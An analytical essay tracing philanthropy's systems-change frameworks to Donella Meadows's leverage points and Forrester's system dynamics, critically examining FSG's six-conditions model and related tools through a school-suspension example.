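# Systems-Change Frameworks in Philanthropy: Their Origin in Leverage Points, Their Effect on Funding, and Lessons for AI Safety Funders

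## What is systems-change philanthropy, and what did Donella Meadows contribute?

Systems-change philanthropy is grantmaking that aims to change the conditions holding a social problem in place, rather than treat its effects. A foundation concerned with homelessness might pay for shelter beds, but under a systems-change strategy it might instead fund work on the zoning rules that keep cheap housing scarce, or on the poor cooperation between housing and social service agencies. Many foundations and their consultants have described their work this way since about 2016. Several of the frameworks they use draw on an essay by Donella Meadows (1941–2001), an American environmental scientist and lead author of *The Limits to Growth*. Her essay ranks twelve kinds of leverage points, which are places in a system where a small change can produce a large one.

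### How a foundation decides

A private foundation usually gets its money from an endowment, so it has no customers or voters to tell it how well it is doing. Its board of trustees chooses its fields and sets a budget. Senior staff then write a strategy, which often contains a theory of change, an explanation of how the funder expects its grants to lead to results. Program officers, the staff who know a particular field and the organizations in it, look for candidates, assess proposals and recommend grants for the board or the president to approve. The grantee spends the money and sends back a report, which the program officer consults when considering renewal.

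This routine suits bounded projects. A grant to tutor 400 pupils comes with a budget and a list of activities, and a year later the grantee can report how many pupils attended. The main alternative is general operating support, a grant that the recipient may spend as it chooses. This is more useful to a group trying to change a state's school-funding law, which can't know a year ahead which hearing or lawsuit will matter and has much less to count at the end of the year.

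By the late 2010s, some people close to foundations thought the project routine had disappointed. *The Water of Systems Change* (Kania, Kramer and Senge, 2018), a paper for the consultancy FSG, argued that foundations had started and expanded many excellent programs but seldom achieved the lasting change they wanted, because government policy, market incentives, social norms and imbalances of power limit what any single program can do. Its examples included mass incarceration and educational disparities. The paper borrowed a definition of systems change from Social Innovation Generation, a Canadian group: "shifting the conditions that are holding the problem in place." It also blamed funders' own habits, such as setting deadlines to fit a foundation's governance calendar rather than how fast the problem can move.

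FSG sells strategy advice to foundations, and the diagnosis is a practitioner's impression, not based on a count of failed programs. But a simple argument makes it plausible, and Meadows explained that argument using the example of a bathtub.

### Stocks, flows, feedback and delays

The water in a tub is a stock, a quantity that has built up over time. The tap is an inflow and the drain an outflow. The water at the end of any minute equals the water at the start, plus what came in, minus what went out. If the tap delivers 12 litres a minute and the drain removes 10, the tub gains 2 litres a minute. Turning the tap down to 11 slows the rise but doesn't stop it.

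When a bather watches the water level and adjusts the taps to reach the level she wants, she creates a feedback loop. Meadows calls this a negative, or correcting, loop because it pushes the stock back toward a goal. She notes that the goal is invisible, so an observer who saw only the water and the taps would need some time to work out that there was one. Positive feedback loops amplify whatever is already happening. A bathtub has none, but a savings account does, since a larger balance earns more interest, which increases the balance further.

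Delays cause much of the trouble. Meadows once used a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap. A person in that shower turns the tap toward hot, feels no change, turns it further, gets scalded, and overshoots toward cold. Every turn is reasonable given what the person feels at the time, but the delay makes the temperature swing.

Homelessness behaves like the tub. Suppose 600 people in a city lose their homes each year and a foundation's grantee houses 500. The program works, but the number of homeless people still rises by 100 a year. The grantee's report is accurate, but it doesn't show this increase because it covers only the outflow. Whether the foundation should pay to house more people or to keep people from losing their homes depends on what each would cost.

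### The twelve leverage points

Meadows wrote the first list in irritation during a meeting about the new world trade regime (NAFTA, GATT and the World Trade Organization). She thought the proposed safeguards were far too weak for the system they were meant to restrain, so she went to the flip chart and wrote down nine places to intervene. *Whole Earth* published an article based on that list in winter 1997, and *Nonprofit Quarterly* reprinted the article for a charity readership in 2015. The longer 1999 essay has the twelve entries below, from weakest to strongest.

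| Rank | Leverage point | What it means, with an example from Meadows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers | Subsidies, taxes, standards, the minimum wage: how far each tap is open |
| 11 | Buffers | The size of a stock compared with its flows; lakes flood less often than rivers |
| 10 | Physical structure | How the pipes run; Hungary's roads sent cross-country traffic through central Budapest |
| 9 | Delays | Lags compared with the speed of change; power plants take years to build, so capacity overshoots and undershoots demand |
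| 8 | Negative feedback loops | How strong a correction is compared with the disturbance; a thermostat fails if every window is open |
| 7 | Positive feedback loops | How fast growth feeds on itself; slowing population growth gives corrections time to work |
| 6 | Information flows | Who gets to know what; factories that must publish their emissions |
| 5 | Rules | Incentives, punishments and constraints, from constitutions to the grading of students |
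| 4 | Self-organization | The power of a system to build new structure for itself, as in evolution or technical advance |
| 3 | Goals | What the whole system is for; a corporation that seeks growth and control as well as profit |
| 2 | Paradigm | The shared assumptions from which goals and rules come, such as the belief that growth is good |
| 1 | Transcending paradigms | Treating no worldview as final, and so being free to choose among them |

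The expansion from nine leverage points to twelve was smaller than it looks. The 1997 article already had a tenth entry, numbered zero, on transcending paradigms. It also discussed delays in its entry on numbers, and buffers in its entry on material stocks. In 1999 Meadows gave delays and buffers their own entries and renumbered the list without changing the order of the other ten.

Meadows's two accounts of the flip chart differ, though. In the 1997 version, the third-strongest item was self-organization. In the 1999 version, it was the distribution of power over the rules, and material flows also ranked higher than in 1997. Power over the rules is not a separate item in either finished ranking. She discussed it under rules, where she advised anyone looking for a system's deepest faults to find out who controls its rules.

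### What the ranking rests on

Meadows's list rests on experience. She wrote that the systems community "has a lot of lore about leverage points", and she traced her list to decades of modeling by many people. She also admitted that the flip-chart version was "not exactly tightly reasoned". Systems analysts and activists sent her questions, and she added items, deleted some and changed the order. Neither version includes a test that compares the measured effects of interventions of different ranks in comparable systems.

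Meadows's examples don't show that her ranking is correct. To illustrate the power of information, she describes a subdivision of identical houses where some electric meters were in the front hall and others in the basement. Households with the meter in view used 30 percent less electricity. This is an anecdote, which she introduces with "the story goes". Her better example is the 1986 US requirement that factories publicly report their hazardous air emissions. By 1990, she writes, emissions had dropped 40 percent, but that figure comes with no estimate of how emissions would have changed without the law. Even if disclosure caused the whole drop, the example would show only that information can work, not that information (rank 6) works better than a stricter air quality standard (rank 12), which is the kind of comparison her ranking implies.

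The ranks are also somewhat inconsistent in what they measure. They mix how much a change would do with how easily anyone could bring it about, and they mix them differently at the two ends of the list. Meadows says that she would place delays high on the list, except that people can seldom change them. Buffers sit near the bottom for much the same reason, since a dam's capacity, for example, is set in concrete. But she does not mark paradigms down for being hard to change. She considers the objection that they may be harder to change than anything else and so belong at the bottom, and replies that a new way of seeing requires nothing physical and can come to one person in a millisecond. She then grants that societies resist a challenge to their paradigm harder than any other kind of change. That resistance matters to a foundation, which is trying to change a society rather than one person.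 Meadows did not set out to answer whether a funder should spend by rank.

Meadows was more open about these limits than many who cite her. She called the order "slithery" and said every item has exceptions. For example, numbers become powerful when they enter a range that sets off something higher on the list. An interest rate does this when it governs how fast debt compounds, but she thought such critical numbers were rarer than people suppose. She called the list an invitation to think more broadly about systems, not a recipe for finding leverage points. The chapter *Leverage Points* in her posthumous book *Thinking in Systems* keeps the twelve ranks and still describes them as a work in progress. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, argued that designers working on social systems still need a theory of leverage.

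### The right lever, the wrong direction

The warning most relevant to philanthropy came from Meadows's teacher, Jay Forrester. He was an engineer who had designed automatic control devices for the US Navy before he founded system dynamics, the computer simulation of stocks and feedback loops, at MIT in the 1950s. According to Meadows, Forrester would analyze a company, find a leverage point in its inventory or personnel policy, and then discover that the staff already knew about it and were all pushing it in the wrong direction.

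Forrester's own published version, *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), is more pessimistic. He argued that social systems have "a few sensitive influence points" and that these are not where most people expect them. Someone who finds one and relies on intuition will probably still move it in the wrong direction. The two accounts differ on whether insiders can find these points, but in both, finding them is not enough.

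His chief example was urban housing. In his model of a city, cheap housing attracts more low-income people than the city has jobs for and takes up land that employers could have used. Building more cheap housing draws more people into the same shortage of work, and the worsening poverty then produces calls for more housing. Forrester tested four common remedies in the model (job creation, training, federal subsidy and low-cost construction) and found that they ranged from useless to harmful. He concluded that cities should reduce low-income housing to help their poor.

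Meadows wrote that the study "demonstrated" this, which is too strong. A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, and anyone who doubts those has reason to doubt the conclusion. A central assumption here is that people keep moving to any area that becomes more attractive until the advantage is gone. Forrester conceded that a model is only as good as the expertise that goes into it, and a profile in strategy+business describes his core premise about the complexity of social organizations as among the most controversial parts of his work. The housing case illustrates how a well-meant program could worsen the problem it addresses, but it also shows that the "right" direction may depend on a disputed model. Meadows's list ranks rules and information flows, but a funder can't learn from it whether to tighten or loosen a given rule. That requires studying the particular system, which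 Meadows expected to take months or years.

Forrester also thought that policies that improve matters within five to ten years usually make them worse after that, and that policies that help in the long run may do damage at first. He drew this general tendency from his modeling work, and it is hard to check. If he was even partly right, a foundation that judges two-year grants by their final reports could renew the wrong ones.

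### From system dynamics to foundations

Foundations mostly encountered these ideas without the simulations, mainly through Peter Senge, a management scholar at MIT whose book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) brought systems thinking to a business audience. Senge emphasized mental models, the deeply held assumptions that shape how people think and act. In his 1971 paper, Forrester had used the same term for the rough picture of the world that each person uses to make decisions. He thought people were usually more right about how the parts of a system connect than about what those connections would produce over time, so he proposed writing the assumptions down and using a computer to work out the consequences. The management literature instead recommended that people discuss their assumptions openly and question them.

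*The necessary revolution* (Senge, Smith and colleagues, 2008) pictures any situation as an iceberg with four levels. The visible tip is events, or what just happened. Below them are patterns or trends, then the structures that produce the patterns, and at the bottom the mental models that shape the structures. *The Systems Thinker* applies this to the stock market: the day's index is an event, its course over several months is a pattern, and the economic and political factors that interact to move prices are structure. The mental models are the beliefs and values of the people and organizations involved, which they rarely discuss.

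Nobody seems to know who first drew the iceberg model. *Haptical Recording Experience* finds no single publication behind the term and notes that Senge's earlier book explains the idea without using the name. The iceberg now circulates alongside Meadows's list of leverage points. The Donella Meadows Project offers the iceberg as a poster on its *Systems Thinking Resources* page, and the Project says the leverage points essay is the most-accessed item in its archive. Both the iceberg and the list place the strongest causes at the deepest level, in people's assumptions. The iceberg is much easier to draw in a board meeting, but it omits the strength of feedback loops and the length of delays, which Forrester's method was designed to calculate.

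Senge co-wrote FSG's 2018 paper, so the line of influence to foundations is direct. The paper sorts the conditions that hold problems in place into six kinds, with mental models at the deepest level, and a footnote credits both the iceberg and Meadows's essay for the arrangement. FSG also used Meadows's term in *New Resource*, which introduced a companion exercise and told newcomers that the paper would help them understand the "key leverage points" in the systems they cared about.

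A foundation can easily relabel its grants, describing them in systems-change terms without changing which grants it makes, to whom, or on what conditions. For example, a program officer who used to fund tutoring can describe the same twelve-month grant to the same organization as an investment in changing a school system's practices. Another foundation with the same strategy document might stop funding tutoring, give an advocacy group five years of general operating support, and accept reports with far fewer countable results. The two foundations' theories of change could read almost identically. Did the frameworks change what foundations decided to fund, or only how they described it?

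## What does the six-conditions framework say, and does it follow from Meadows?

A framework can change a foundation's grants only if the staff learn something new from it about where to put the money. FSG's 2018 paper is a good one to examine because Kania and colleagues wrote it for this purpose. They thought funders found systems change hard to grasp and apply, and wanted to give them "an actionable model".

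### Six conditions at three levels

*The Water of Systems Change* names six conditions that typically help hold a social or environmental problem in place. It arranges them in an inverted triangle with three levels, from most to least visible. The table below shortens the paper's definitions. The examples come from the Collective Impact Forum's *The Water of Systems Change Action Learning Exercise*, a worksheet FSG produced to go with the paper.

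| Level | Condition | What it covers | Example from schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Policies | Rules, regulations and priorities of governments and organizations | School disciplinary protocols |
| Explicit | Practices | Activities meant to make progress on the problem, including procedures and informal shared habits | Teachers underprepared for diverse classrooms |
| Explicit | Resource flows | The distribution of money, people, knowledge, information and infrastructure | Grassroots organizations starved of resources |
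| Semi-explicit | Relationships and connections | The quality of contact and communication, especially between people with different histories and views | Contentious relations between parents and teachers |
| Semi-explicit | Power dynamics | Who holds decision-making power, authority and influence, formal or informal | Students with no voice in district decisions |
| Implicit | Mental models | Deeply held beliefs and taken-for-granted ways of operating | Teachers and administrators who assume that certain students can't learn |

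The conditions affect one another. For instance, a change in what legislators believe may lead to a new policy, and poor relationships between organizations may stop a good practice from spreading.

Kania and colleagues' main claim is that changes to policies, practices and resource flows are unlikely to last without work at the other two levels. They acknowledge that such changes can have powerful effects and that ordinary evaluation methods can often measure them. Later in the paper they make the stronger claim that unless funders and grantees learn to work on mental models, any changes at the other two levels will be temporary or incomplete at best.

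They support this with short cases, including the US Affordable Care Act and Europe's refugee crisis. In the refugee crisis, politicians admitted more refugees and paid for resettlement without winning over their own citizens, and the backlash in Germany, Italy and the UK then threatened to reverse the policy. This fits the claim, but the authors don't consider other explanations, such as the speed of the arrivals, or look for policies that lasted without any change in public beliefs.

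"The Water of Systems Change" uses same-sex marriage in the US as an example of shifting mental models, but the example fits less well than the paper suggests. Activists first argued that same-sex couples should have equal rights, which failed to connect with most people. After much research, some of them argued instead that two people in love should be able to marry, and they won enough support to succeed. But the paper describes that second idea as a mental model that was already widely accepted. If so, the activists changed the law by appealing to an existing belief rather than by changing one. A defender of the framework could reply that each person holds several mental models and that a campaign can bring a different one to the fore. That is plausible, but then "shifting mental models" covers a good advertising decision as well as a deep change in a society's assumptions.

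*The Water of Systems Change* also asks foundations to examine themselves. It argues that a foundation's own policies, power relations and unspoken assumptions limit what it can achieve outside the organization, and that funders "cannot support efforts that run counter to their own mental models." Taken literally, this means that trustees who think poverty comes from bad choices can't fund a group that blames low wages, however good its proposal, until they change their minds.

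A footnote illustrates this demand with research by Avila Kilmurray and Barry Knight that included 54 foundations in 22 countries. Some of these foundations set their own agenda and looked for grantees who could carry it out and who had a track record and a clear theory of change. Others let the agenda develop from their grantees' experience, and a theory of change put them off. To move from the first group to the second, a foundation would have to choose different grantees or give them different terms, not just relabel its grants.

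### The exercise, applied to school suspensions

The worksheet for applying the framework has six questions. FSG suggests that a group spend three to four hours on it after everyone has read the paper, preferably with people who see the issue from different positions.

Suppose a foundation's education staff meet with two principals and several parents. For question 1, they must name an issue, and they choose the local district's suspension of too many pupils, especially Black boys. For question 2, they must describe the change they hope to see in five years, on a scale that matches the problem. FSG adds that a change this large would probably take more than expanding one program. The group writes that it wants to halve suspensions and close the racial gap.

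Question 3 is the diagnosis. The group fills in one row for each condition, naming whatever now keeps the problem going:

- **Policies:** the discipline code prescribes suspension for "defiance", which it doesn't define.
- **Practices:** new teachers get almost no training in calming a classroom.
- **Resource flows:** the district spends more on security guards than on counselors.
- **Relationships and connections:** parents hear from the school only when something has gone wrong.
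- **Power dynamics:** no parent or pupil sits on the committee that writes the code.
- **Mental models:** principals assume that sending a boy home teaches him a lesson.

Question 4 has the same six rows, but the group now enters strategies and the people required for each. The group might propose a narrower code, which would require the school board, and a series of talks with principals about how suspension affects a pupil's later record.

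In questions 5 and 6, participants repeat the diagnosis and the strategies, this time for themselves and their own organizations. The worksheet's examples for foundations include grant cycles that don't match the pace of change, application procedures that favor certain organizations, departments that don't talk to each other, and a lack of candor between board and staff. Our foundation might notice that its one-year grants to a parents' group always run out before the school board votes on the code.

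The last part suggests next steps. FSG tells the group that it is "operating with hypotheses" and should start by researching the most important ones. A group that already has a strategy can compare it with the completed worksheet to see what is missing. FSG also suggests sharing the results, repeating the exercise with a larger group, looking for new partners, and using the output to start a discussion with the board.

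The worksheet is useful for an afternoon's work. Anyone who fills in the power row honestly would probably notice that the people the code affects have no say in it, and a foundation that lengthens its grants because of question 5 has made a real change. But the worksheet has no step for estimating how much each row contributes to the problem or what it would cost to change it, so the group finishes with at least six strategies and no way to choose between them. FSG also asks what is missing from the current strategy but never what the foundation should stop funding, so the group can add a few lines and leave every existing grant in place.

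The worksheet also leaves out the links between the rows, although "The Water of Systems Change" stresses that the conditions are intertwined. Suppose that suspended boys miss lessons, fall behind, misbehave more, and are suspended again. This positive feedback loop could keep suspensions high even after the principals have changed their minds. People can fill in all six rows without drawing the loop. If they drew it, they might see that tutoring boys during a suspension could weaken it, but systems-change funders tend to treat programs like tutoring as shallow.

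### The six conditions beside the twelve leverage points

The table below places each of Meadows's leverage points in the six-conditions framework. The placements are a matter of judgment, since Kania and colleagues took only the idea of levels from her and don't make the comparison themselves.

| Meadows's rank | Leverage point | Nearest condition | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers | Policies (a tax or standard) or resource flows (a subsidy) | Explicit |
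| 11 | Buffers | None | – |
| 10 | Physical structure | Resource flows, which include infrastructure | Explicit |
| 9 | Delays | None, though the authors criticize funders' arbitrary deadlines | – |
| 8 | Negative feedback loops | None, though the authors say conditions can counteract each other | – |
| 7 | Positive feedback loops | None, though the authors say conditions can reinforce each other | – |
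| 6 | Information flows | Resource flows, which include information | Explicit |
| 5 | Rules | Policies | Explicit |
| 4 | Self-organization | None | – |
| 3 | Goals | None, apart from the "priorities" within policies | – |
| 2 | Paradigm | Mental models | Implicit |
| 1 | Transcending paradigms | None, though funders' self-examination is a step toward it | – |
| Not ranked | Power | Power dynamics | Semi-explicit |
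| Not ranked | Relationships | Relationships and connections | Semi-explicit |

The framework's mental models match Meadows's paradigm most clearly, and both are at or near the deepest level. The framework loses most of the order she gives to the leverage points between paradigm and numbers.

Rules and information flows have moved the furthest from their place in Meadows's list. She ranks them well above subsidies and standards, but the framework puts all four on the explicit level, which supposedly can't produce lasting change by itself. Suppose our foundation has to choose between paying for two more counselors and backing a campaign to make the district publish its suspensions by school and race. Both would go under resource flows on the worksheet. Meadows would count the counselors as a change in a number and the published figures as a new flow of information, which she ranks six places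 higher. Her ranking may be wrong here, but it gives the staff a reason to discuss the difference.

Most of what the framework leaves out of Meadows's list concerns how a system behaves over time: buffers, delays and both kinds of feedback loop. Without them, it is hard to say what "holding a problem in place" means. In Meadows's bathtub, a correcting feedback loop holds the water level in place. The worksheet gives a group no way to test for such a loop, so the group can list a condition that keeps suspensions high alongside one that merely occurs in the same schools. Telling the two apart would take follow-up research.

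Goals are a stranger omission. Kania and colleagues mention "societal norms and goals" among the constraints on programs at the start of their paper, but don't make goals one of the six conditions. *Deconstructing the Bird Cage*, which Eyoel, Kania and Syman wrote about 18 months later for the venture philanthropy organization New Profit, adds that people should clarify a system's purpose before they look for barriers to change. They cite Meadows on the importance of purpose and say she called it the "penultimate" leverage point, though goals are third in her ranking. They think a change of purpose can transform all six conditions, which would make it stronger than anything in the original triangle.

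"The Water of Systems Change" uses the example of FoodCorps, a nonprofit that works on food in American schools and wants healthy food to be the sole purpose of school meal programs. The paper lists districts' reliance on meal programs for revenue as a structural barrier. But a cafeteria that has to earn money may have a different goal from one that exists to feed children well, so the example shows why the framework should have made goals a separate condition.

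But Eyoel and colleagues also write that systems produce exactly what people designed them to produce. Their example is school and criminal justice policies that channel young people of color into jail, which they attribute to intentional decisions by those in power. That may be right about some of those policies, but as a general rule it conflicts with Forrester's view that well-meaning people often push a system in the wrong direction. A funder who assumes a problem was designed will look for the people who benefit from it, while one who follows Forrester will also consider whether the people trying to solve it, including the funder, are making it worse.

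The framework improves on Meadows's list in one respect, by listing power and relationships as separate conditions. A school board member who can block a new discipline code is easy to overlook in a diagram of stocks and flows, but a foundation using these two semi-explicit conditions has to consider her.

### Where the conditions came from

Kania and colleagues say that others had already described the six conditions in various ways, and they name two sources. One is *Building Ecosystems for Systems Change* (Draimin and Spitz, 2022), a report from Social Innovation Generation, the Canadian group whose definition of systems change Kania and colleagues use. (The online copy is dated 2022, but FSG was already citing the report in 2018.) The report discusses a session that the group and Oxfam held in London in September 2014. It defines root causes as the conditions that created a problem and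 entrench it in society, and it mentions relationships, power, resource flows and culture in passing. A web summary, Social Innovation Exchange's *Building ecosystems for systems change*, describes the need to shift "the systems holding a problem in place", which is nearly the definition FSG adopted.

Draimin and Spitz don't rank these conditions. They quote Meadows, but from a different essay, on the need to listen to a system instead of imposing one's will on it. They also see much more value in conflict than FSG does. One of their headings reads "Rage is critical," and they think dissent can matter as much as collaboration.

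The other source, the ABLe Change framework, is a closer match. Pennie Foster-Fishman and Erin Watson, psychologists at Michigan State University, developed it for community projects. ABLe stands for "Above and Below the Line", and *The ABLe Change Framework* (Foster-Fishman and Watson, 2011) puts the content of a change above the line and the work of carrying it out below. Above the line, a community examines six characteristics of its system: the available programs and supports, connections, power dynamics, regulations, norms, and interdependencies (feedback and the ways the other parts reinforce each other). Below the line, the community asks whether people are ready and able to make the change, and whether the change will spread and last.

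The list had changed by 2014, when the workshop handbook *Promoting Systems Change Using the ABLe Change Framework* (Foster-Fishman and Watson, 2014) dropped interdependencies and used mindsets, components, connections, regulations, resources and power. Four of these are FSG's mental models, relationships, resource flows and power dynamics under other names. The handbook's "regulations" covers both policies and practices, which FSG separates, and its "components", the range and quality of local services, has no exact counterpart in FSG's list. FSG cites only the 2011 paper and may never have seen the handbook. FSG's list also leaves out feedback, which was one of the six items in the 2011 paper.

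FSG also left out most of what was below the line. Foster-Fishman and Watson cite research that attributes the failure of about half of organizational innovations to inadequate implementation. Their later paper, *Creating Habits for Inclusive Change* (2018), describes a statewide early childhood effort with 54 local coalitions, most of them fairly good at working together. Only 16 percent of the 1,107 members said their organization had acted to change its own policies and procedures in support of the shared goals. More such action was associated with better coordination of services and easier access to them. This suggests that people can share a diagnosis and work well together without changing much.

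The evidence for ABLe itself comes mainly from places where its creators, Foster-Fishman and Watson, worked. Beginning in 2007, they helped local agencies in Saginaw County, Michigan, reform services for young people with severe emotional disorders. They reported better access to services, better coordination and more trust between organizations, based on 41 interviews, a survey of 24 leaders, managers and staff, and observations of 69 meetings. They later counted more than 80 actions to change the system in the first six months. The people reporting these results had helped produce them. The case shows that a community can use this kind of list and do a good deal with it, but with no comparison county, it can't show how Saginaw would have fared without one.

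Foster-Fishman and Watson also described the problem of relabeling, seven years before FSG's paper. They wrote that many initiatives claimed to target systems change but mainly set up new programs or expanded old ones. They thought a better analysis of the system would help, and FSG later had much the same hope for the six conditions.

FSG added the levels, which the ABLe lists don't have. The 2014 handbook calls mindsets one of the most powerful levers, but it doesn't put them on a deeper level than the other characteristics.

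### Are the hidden conditions the powerful ones?

In a footnote, Kania and colleagues say that the levels reflect both how visible a condition is and how able it is to transform a system. A single vertical axis can show both only if the least visible conditions are always the most powerful. Kania and colleagues give no argument for this, and it isn't obviously true. A school funding formula, for example, is a policy that may matter a great deal, but it may sit in a spreadsheet that only the finance office reads.

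How visible a condition is also depends on a person's place in the system. "The Water of Systems Change" points out that the unspoken norms protecting sexual harassers at work were highly visible to the people suffering from them. For those people the condition was explicit, so it isn't clear which level it belongs on. The framework seems to take the view of someone fairly comfortable in the system, perhaps a foundation officer. The authors come close to admitting this when they warn that, as white men, they will have blind spots.

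The paper also qualifies its claim about power. Its subtitle describes the less explicit conditions as "more powerful", but another footnote says that mental models are "not necessarily 'more causative'" than the other conditions. The paper explains that people are much less likely to shift a policy or another condition unless mental models shift too.

These statements can both be true if other changes need the right mental models in order to work, but mental models don't have more effect than those other changes. In that case, mental models aren't always a good place to spend money, because the right ones may already be there. If the principals in our district already dislike suspensions, the foundation should pay for whatever else is needed, which may be legal drafting.

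Even if the claim is only that systems change requires a shift in mental models, the paper's first example doesn't fit it well. "The Water of Systems Change" says that the Affordable Care Act was one of the largest policy changes in decades and that its supporters never established a new public narrative about why uninsured Americans deserve care. So a very large policy change happened without the shift in mental models. The paper uses the case to argue that such a change is fragile, which is a separate claim, since a policy may be easy to pass and hard to keep, or the reverse.

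The 2018 paper called lasting change "unlikely" without work on the deeper levels, but Eyoel and colleagues call it "not possible" without significant attention to them. They say that conversations with people working for change have reinforced their themes, but that they can't yet report many successes because the work takes years. This is weak evidence that lasting change is impossible without such attention.

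The image in their title comes from the feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye, who compared oppression to a birdcage. No single wire would stop the bird, but together they confine it. Eyoel and colleagues conclude that removing one bar leaves the bird trapped and that people must consider all six conditions. This is close to the opposite of a leverage point. In a system with leverage points, a foundation with $2 million should find one and concentrate its money there, but in a cage it should work on one bar only when others are working on the rest. FSG's suggestion that groups look for partners helps a little with the second case. But the framework presents leverage points and cages as if they called for the same strategy, so a foundation would have to work out for itself which kind of system it faces.

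### What could count against it?

The hardest problem comes from the same footnote, where Kania and colleagues say that the only reliable way to know that mental models have shifted is to see shifts in the other conditions, since people's stated assumptions can differ from the ones they act on. This is a sensible warning about surveys, but it is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that people can define and measure each condition independently.

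No result could disprove the main claim, that policies last only when mental models shift, if observers have to infer mental models from visible changes. When a district narrows its discipline code and the new code is still in force five years later, such an observer will conclude that mental models shifted. The observer would have concluded that they hadn't if the district had restored the old code, which would also fit the claim.

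A fair test needs a measure of mental models that doesn't depend on whether the policy lasts. Researchers could give principals written descriptions of the same incident, changing only the pupil's race, and ask what punishment they would choose. This isn't perfect, but it measures the assumptions principals use better than asking them whether they are biased.

Suppose 40 districts narrow their discipline codes, and the principals' answers had shifted beforehand in 20 of them. If 16 of those 20 districts still have the new code five years later, compared with only 6 of the others, that supports the claim. If the numbers are 15 and 14, that counts against it, at least for school discipline. Districts whose principals change their minds may differ in other ways too, so a gap wouldn't prove the claim. But if studies in several fields clearly find no gap, a funder should doubt that work on mental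 models is what makes policies last.

The authors could object that such a test misunderstands systems. They write that constantly fluctuating activity makes it impossible to determine cause and effect in the traditional, linear way, and they recommend gathering data from many sources and looking for patterns. This objection has some merit, because beliefs and policies influence each other, and a study that measures each once may miss most of that interaction. But the authors make causal claims themselves. For example, they say that relationships brokered by the Hilton Foundation in Los Angeles had an impact far larger than its grants. If the evidence is good enough to support such claims, similar evidence should be able to count against them.

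A better defense of the six conditions is that they guide funders' attention and are not a theory of what causes what. *The Water of Systems Change* says that foundations have long worked on policies, practices and money, while mental models are the newest part of the work for many of them. If most funders look only at the top of the triangle, the framework will help by making them look at the rest, even if its levels are in the wrong order. The worksheet fits this defense, because FSG tells users to treat what they write as hypotheses and check them.

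This seems right as a defense of the worksheet. A checklist can be useful without being true, and this one covers things that a foundation could easily overlook. But the defense doesn't support the claims about what lasts. A foundation that moves money from drafting a discipline code to changing what principals believe is relying on those claims. *The Water of Systems Change* offers some suggestive cases for them, but doesn't compare policies backed by such beliefs with policies that weren't.

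## What other systems-change tools do funders use, and how do they differ?

Funders who want more than a checklist can choose from many other tools. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2023), a nonprofit that advises donors, wrote that the spread of systems-change approaches had produced a rich field but also confusion. Much of the difference between the tools is in whether a funder has to predict what its grants will do.

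Jewlya Lynn, a strategy consultant, and Julia Coffman, of the Center for Evaluation Innovation, think foundations often mix two approaches, which they call systems dynamics and systems emergence, without noticing (Lynn and Coffman, 2024, *Passing in the dark*). Under systems dynamics, a funder aims at points of high leverage and predicts the changes that will follow. Under systems emergence, it looks for parts of the system that lack resources, then experiments there. The table below draws on their summary of the article, *Making Visible Philanthropy's Hidden and Conflicting Mental Models for Systems Change*.

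| | Systems dynamics | Systems emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Concentrate on leverage points, often inside feedback loops | Try things in parts of the system that seem ripe or neglected, and drop them when they stop being relevant |
| Grants | Fund work at the chosen points | Fund time-limited experiments and long partnerships with groups that share the funder's values |
| Theory of change | Predict short- and long-term outcomes and how one leads to the next | Describe a future worth achieving, with only loose hypotheses about the way there |
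| Evaluation | Check whether the predicted process is happening | Learn in real time which outcomes emerge |
| Typical tools | Systems maps, causal-loop diagrams, network analysis | Emergent strategy, futures thinking, the Cynefin framework |

Under systems dynamics, the foundation that wants its local district to suspend fewer boys might choose the discipline code as its leverage point and fund a three-year campaign. It might predict a school board vote in the second year and fewer suspensions in the third. Its evaluator would look for evidence of each step, for example by asking board members whether the parents' testimony influenced them. Under systems emergence, the foundation might instead give $20,000 each to a teacher who settles disputes without suspensions, a pupils' newspaper and a parents' group that nobody has funded before. It would meet the grantees every few months and put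 more money into whatever seemed to be working.

Lynn and Coffman say that systems dynamics is more common in philanthropy and that systems emergence deserves more attention, but they don't recommend one over the other. They think funders should choose based on the system and how much is known about it, not because a model is familiar, a trusted consultant has the tools for it, or every department has to file the same reports. Their article includes three case studies of foundation strategies, one for each model and one in which the two conflicted.

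They base the claim that mismatches undermine the work on their long experience as strategists and evaluators, not on a comparison of well-matched and badly matched strategies. The claim is still plausible, because a program officer can't experiment freely if the board wants to know in advance what each experiment will achieve.

### Drawing a causal-loop map

The Omidyar Group, which represents the philanthropic and other interests of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, teaches a detailed method for finding leverage points. Its workbook, *Systems Practice*, is for teams that want to apply a systems approach. The OECD's *Systems Practice Workbook* page lists the phases as launch, gain clarity, find leverage, act strategically, and learn and adapt. Acumen Academy's online course, also called *Systems Practice*, adds free access to mapping software and 35 videos featuring the Omidyar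 Group's systems coach, Rob Ricigliano.

*Systems Practice*, by The Omidyar Group and +Acumen, has a group begin by setting a "guiding star", its long-term vision for the system, and a "near star", a closer goal on the way there. Participants then explore the forces at work, build them into feedback loops, join the loops into a map and show the map to others. They look for leverage only after these steps.

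Suppose our foundation's near star is to halve suspensions. From its list of forces, the group picks five variables, things that can rise or fall: disruptive incidents, suspensions, lessons missed, pupils behind in their work, and disruptive pupils in class. It draws an arrow wherever one variable affects another. A plus sign means that the two move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions:

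- Disruptive incidents → suspensions (+)
- Suspensions → lessons missed (+)
- Lessons missed → pupils behind (+, after some months)
- Pupils behind → disruptive incidents (+)
- Suspensions → disruptive pupils in class (−)
- Disruptive pupils in class → disruptive incidents (+)

A loop is a path of arrows that leads back to where it started. If it has an odd number of minus signs, it is a balancing loop, which Meadows calls a negative feedback loop. Otherwise, it is a reinforcing, or positive, loop.

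This map has one balancing loop and one reinforcing loop. In the balancing loop, incidents lead to suspensions, which take disruptive pupils out of the room and so reduce incidents. It has one minus sign and works the same day. In the reinforcing loop, suspensions cause pupils to miss lessons, which leads to more incidents. It has no minus signs and takes months, and the six-conditions worksheet has nowhere to record it. Because of the delay, a principal who suspends a pupil sees a calmer classroom at once but may never connect the suspension with trouble the following spring.

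To choose a leverage point, the group considers which arrows it could weaken. A narrower discipline code would weaken the arrow from incidents to suspensions, and tutoring would weaken the arrow from missed lessons to falling behind. The course teaches participants to write their choice as a leverage hypothesis, an account of how they aim to create the change. The group might write that if the board removes "defiance" from the code, boys will stay in lessons and incidents will fall within two years.

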